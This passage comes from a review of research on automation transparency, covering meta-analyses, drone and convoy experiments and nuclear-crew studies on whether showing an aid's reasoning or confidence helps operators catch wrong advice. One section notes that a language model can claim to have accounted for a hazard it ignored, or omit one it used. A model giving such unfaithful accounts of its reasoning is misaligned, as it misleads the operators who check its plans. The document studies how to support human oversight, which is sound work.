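A display can also tell people how often the software is right in similar cases, without explaining its reasoning. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), a study sponsored by the US Army Research Office, tested this idea with 272 American adults. Participants used facts such as age, education and working hours to predict whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, and the rest had advice from a machine-learning model (not a language model) that was right in 32 of 40 cases.

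The first group saw only the recommendation, and the second also learned that the software was right 80% of the time. The third saw the software's confidence in each prediction. The fourth saw its accuracy for similar people, based on a second model that the researchers had trained to predict the software's mistakes. The confidence and accuracy figures were appropriately low in four of the eight cases where the advice was wrong, and misleadingly high in the other four.

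| Added to the recommendation | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate, all wrong advice | When the figure was low | When the figure was high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

These rates are rough estimates from the published statistical models, for a participant of average age with a typical practice score. The last two columns group the wrong-advice cases according to the figures that the third and fourth groups saw. The other groups judged the same cases without seeing those figures.

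Participants who saw either the model's confidence or its accuracy for similar people accepted significantly more correct advice. They also rejected significantly more wrong advice when the figure was low, but significantly less when it was high. These two effects largely cancelled out, so the overall rate of rejecting wrong advice didn't change significantly. Participants' own accuracy still improved. Those who saw confidence were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only the recommendation and 78% for those who worked alone.

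Behzad and colleagues conclude that describing the software's strengths and weaknesses helped people judge its advice slightly better than showing its confidence did, but the differences between the two groups were not significant. A second model predicted the software's mistakes with only 66% accuracy, so a more accurate one might have helped more.

Based on the estimates in the table, showing a drone operator the agent's accuracy in similar cases would increase the total number of errors caught unless more than about 70% of the agent's errors came with a misleadingly high accuracy figure. A low figure could alert operators to the risk on foggy missions if the agent often fails in fog, but it couldn't alert them to a flooded ford if the agent had no report of the flood.

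### Checking a drone plan from a language model

Suppose a language model recommends drone 1 in the storm mission and writes, "Drone 1 will arrive first, in 20 minutes, even allowing for the weather." The operator can find the storm on the map, add its 10-minute delay, and see that drone 2 would arrive sooner. This works whether or not the sentence describes how the model chose the drone, because the operator is checking the plan, not the model's reasoning. The finding that people catch more errors when checking is easy should therefore apply to language models too, as long as operators have their own accurate information.

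Checking for a missing hazard worked with the scripted aid's symbols but is less reliable with explanations from machine-learning and language models. A language model can mention a storm that had no effect on its recommendation, or take one into account without mentioning it. An operator who reads that the plan allows for the weather may skip the calculation that would have shown the plan was wrong.

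The gains in the American drone experiments may be even harder to reproduce. Mercado and colleagues' participants probably caught many errors by noticing that the agent had not considered something in the commander's messages, such as the need for concealment. If a language model is given the messages and writes about concealment even when its plan ignores it, the operator loses that clue. Showing the agent's reasoning could then increase correct rejections less, or not at all, even with the same operators and mission.

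A designer could avoid part of this problem by having the language model propose a plan and an ordinary program calculate the arrival times. The display would show those times and list the hazards included in the calculation. Operators could then check the list for a missing storm, as they did with the scripted aid, but they still couldn't learn from it why the language model proposed that plan rather than another.

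## What reviews and pooled analyses find

A single experiment can rarely detect a modest change in how often operators reject wrong recommendations, because each participant sees few of them. Pooling experiments gives a more precise estimate if they compared similar displays and measured similar outcomes.

### Six experiments on one task

Tatasciore and colleagues added a pooled analysis to their 2025 paper because its two experiments hadn't reproduced the overall gain in sensitivity that the laboratory had found before. They averaged the difference between the fuller and sparser displays across these two experiments and four earlier ones on the drone task, giving more weight to the more precise experiments.

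The fuller display raised the hit rate and sensitivity but had no reliable effect on the correct-rejection rate. People also leaned more towards agreeing with the aid, made correct decisions faster, reported a lower workload, trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude that sensitivity rose because people accepted more good advice rather than because they caught more errors.

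The lack of a reliable effect doesn't prove that the true effect is zero. Correct rejections rose by one percentage point among students who saw no confidence labels in the 2024 experiment, but fell by an estimated five points in the first 2025 experiment.

Tatasciore and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to the next. In a hypothetical example, six experiments each measure the change in correct rejections with a margin of error of five points. If the true change is the same in all six, their average has a margin of about two points. If the true changes vary with a standard deviation of four points, the average has a margin of nearly four points. The random-effects model, which allows for this wider margin, makes sense here because the experiments differed in their deadlines and other conditions.

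Pooling one laboratory's work has advantages. The experiments used nearly the same map, vehicles and scoring, so the average combines comparable results. Researchers can also include their own disappointing results, which outside reviewers might never see. For this reason, Tatasciore and colleagues argue that pooled analyses should include every result.

Six experiments on one task can't show what happens on other tasks or with other kinds of error, such as those an agent makes because it doesn't know the commander's intent. More experiments of this kind would only make the average more precise. Averaging also can't remove the effect of a flaw that the displays share. If the green outline around the aid's preferred scores draws people towards wrong advice, it will do so in every experiment that uses it.

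The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's one-line summary of the paper by Tatasciore and colleagues begins, "Greater system transparency improves human accuracy of automation use." A designer who read only that sentence could easily expect transparency to help operators catch more errors.

### A much larger pool

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) reached a more favourable result. It drew on 81 studies, according to *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a 2023 talk by Rajabiyazdi about her own meta-analysis.

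Short, whose thesis Wickens co-advised, reports the main results as effect sizes. An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that results measured on different scales can be averaged. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of more transparency | All results | Routine tasks | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
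| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues describe the benefit to accuracy as large and say their analysis covered both normal operations and automation failures. The table shows a large benefit in routine tasks but a slightly below-medium benefit when the automation failed, which is the situation closer to catching wrong advice.

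The failure result also seems to rest on much less evidence. If the overall figure of −0.99 is a weighted average of −1.02 for routine tasks and −0.44 for failure recovery, routine tasks account for about 95% of the weight and failure recovery for only about 5%. With 40 equally precise results on error rates, for example, two would concern failures.

The gap between −1.02 and −0.44 may still exaggerate how much less transparency helps when automation fails. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on routine tasks and 20 on catching failures, both effects would equal about 9 points. Standard deviations this different are plausible. In the first 2025 drone experiment, hit rates had a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points. With only ten wrong recommendations per person, chance alone would give correct-rejection rates a standard deviation of about 14 points.

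The results for dependence are harder to interpret. Transparency increased dependence much more in failure recovery than in routine tasks, but people's error rate fell. It should have risen if they depended more on the automation when it was wrong. The two results may come from different experiments, or some researchers may have measured dependence over a whole session that included a failure. If they measured it only on the failed trials, the increase would suggest misuse.

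Automation can also fail without giving wrong advice. If a system stops working and the operator has to take over, recovery depends on noticing the failure and knowing what to do next. A display that helps with a takeover won't necessarily help an operator reject a plausible but wrong route.

Sargent and colleagues also defined transparency broadly. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the definition included confidence ratings, instructions about the aid's algorithm, and the raw data behind its advice. Raw data can let operators work out the answer themselves, so part of the large benefit could come from better evidence rather than from seeing the aid's reasoning.

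### Ten studies with no clear average benefit

Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, part of a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, used stricter rules. She accepted only randomised experiments in which the display disclosed information about the automation. Each also had to fit one of three comparisons she had defined in advance: adding one type of information, two, or more than two. She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance.

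Her analysis of adding a single type of information included ten studies. In her online summary, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that we can't conclude from them that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. In the talk, she goes further and says she sees "little evidence" that transparency is a principle that generalises across systems.

Ten studies can easily fail to show a real benefit, so her result doesn't contradict a moderate average improvement. She also lists serious limitations. Many papers didn't report results in a form she could use, and she had not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk that researchers had left negative results unpublished.

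Her method also can't isolate correct rejections unless the original papers did. She calculated each effect size from the study's design, its sample size and its F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them. An F statistic for overall accuracy combines hits and correct rejections, so a display that raised one and lowered the other could appear to have no effect.

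Rajabiyazdi also asks what would happen if someone added transparency to a new system. An army choosing a display for a new vehicle faces this question. It needs a prediction interval, which covers the range of effects, because the margin of error around an average describes only the typical effect. In the invented example with six experiments whose true effects vary, the average has a margin of nearly four points, but the effect in a seventh setting could differ from the average by about nine points. The prediction interval would be wider still after allowing for how poorly six experiments measure the variation.

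### What the systematic review counted

Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each of the 17 studies in their review found an improvement, a decline or no effect for situation awareness, workload and performance. They found a generally favourable trend, but they didn't average the effects, so a small effect counts as much as a large one.

Only six of the 17 studies asked participants to respond to an agent's proposals. In the others, people supervised or watched automation, so most of the review's evidence is not directly about rejecting advice.

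Even among those six, the review's discussion of performance reports gains in both correct acceptances and correct rejections for only one, the base-defence experiment by Mercado and colleagues. It reports that Stowers and colleagues replicated these gains, but describes their result as a higher percentage of correct responses. It also reports improved decision accuracy in the Australian experiment with the "Recommender", which Tatasciore and colleagues seem to read in the opposite way, but does not separate acceptances from rejections.

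The review also excluded technical reports and theses. Wright and colleagues published the convoy experiments in a technical report, and the convoy task isn't among the six the review describes. The review therefore omits the clearest case in which adding information about the agent's reasoning made people catch fewer errors.

### Why the conclusions differ

The pooled analyses and the review asked somewhat different questions.

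| Analysis | Evidence | What changed on the display | What it shows about wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 6 experiments on one task | Sparse display replaced by a full one | No reliable change in correct rejections |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 studies | Reasoning, raw data, confidence or instructions | Fewer errors in failure recovery, which may include other failures |
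| Rajabiyazdi | 10 studies | One more type of information | Not separated from other performance |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 studies | More information about the agent | Separate gains described for one study |

What a display already shows can matter as much as the information a researcher adds to it. In Rajabiyazdi's main comparison, the control display could show nothing about the automation or already show several types of information. Adding a first reason to a bare recommendation and adding a fourth detail to a crowded screen would both count as adding one type of information.

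In the first convoy experiment, the measured effect of transparency depends on which messages are compared. Adding a reason to the bare recommendation raised the correct-rejection rate by 35 percentage points, and adding the age of the information then lowered it by 25 points. Comparing only the fullest message with the bare recommendation would show a gain of 10 points.

Reviews could also disagree because they measure different outcomes. For instance, the results from students without confidence labels in the 2024 drone experiment would count as a success in a meta-analysis of sensitivity but as almost no effect in a meta-analysis of correct rejections. Sargent's finding of a large benefit in routine tasks and Tatasciore's finding that correct rejections stayed flat can therefore both be right.

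The disagreement about failures is more substantial, since Sargent and colleagues found a benefit there too. It could reflect the wider range of failures and displays in the studies they pooled, or people could really be better at catching errors with these displays on tasks unlike the drone task. The American base-defence experiments show that such gains are possible. Settling the question would require a meta-analysis that collects correct-rejection rates from experiments in which people accept or reject advice, and compares displays that add reasoning with displays that add independent evidence.

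### Evidence from trained professionals

None of the analyses provides much evidence about experienced operators. Tatasciore and colleagues tested novices whose performance was still improving when the experiments ended, and they caution that experts might use the displays differently. Only four of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review tested people with expertise in the task. Two of those tested ordinary car drivers, and the other two tested airline pilots and nuclear operators.

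The most thorough work with professionals is Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a full nuclear power plant. The first two studied automation that controls individual components, such as the controllers and protective systems that act on their own when conditions change.

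In these two experiments, the more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component and gave more detail on separate screens. Crews also received spoken and written information about what the automation was doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant, completed more of their goals and found their tasks less complex. In the second experiment, crews were more aware of the situation when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

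The third experiment used an agent that carried out the procedures for starting up a cold plant. The crew monitored the agent and stepped in when it was interrupted. With the ordinary display, they had to infer what was happening from the plant's readings. The transparent version added dedicated screens showing the agent's current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts.

Van de Merwe and colleagues report no difference in workload, situation awareness or goal achievement for crews with the added screens. These crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the transparency principle from component automation to agents.

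The drop in checking resembles the result of Loft and colleagues' calculator experiment, where people with a more transparent display verified less. The nuclear result is more worrying because detection fell too. Crews may have neglected the plant's own readings while watching the agent's screens, or taken a detailed record of the agent's actions as a sign that all was well.

However, the agent acted by itself, so these crews weren't accepting or rejecting recommendations. A deviation in the plant could also come from faulty equipment even if the agent had followed the procedure correctly. The experiment is evidence that professionals can monitor less well when they see more of an agent's activity, but it can't provide a correct-rejection rate. The third experiment also differed from the first two in both automation and display layout, so it can't show which difference removed the benefit.

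The study with airline pilots was closer to the convoy and drone tasks. The pilots worked as ground operators who had to find somewhere to land aircraft that couldn't reach their destination. An automated flight planner recommended diversions, and the pilots checked whether they were valid. Van de Merwe's review includes the study in its evidence on transparency, but its discussion of results doesn't report how often pilots rejected bad diversions.

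Two experiments described earlier show how people with relevant experience respond to wrong advice. McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots, and Wickens described an experiment in air traffic control. Both displays helped, but the pilots' display showed the aid's confidence and the air traffic display showed the traffic itself, so neither experiment tested whether seeing the aid's reasons helps. The ship-collision experiments by Pharmer and colleagues don't establish whether it helps ships' officers, because the participants were undergraduates.

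Professionals are also hard to recruit, so it is difficult to get a precise answer. Suppose 12 officers each see four wrong recommendations with a plain display and four with a transparent one, and catch about 70% of them. Even if every decision were independent, the difference between the displays would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Such an experiment would probably detect a benefit as large as the one from adding a reason in the first convoy experiment, but would usually miss one of five or ten points.
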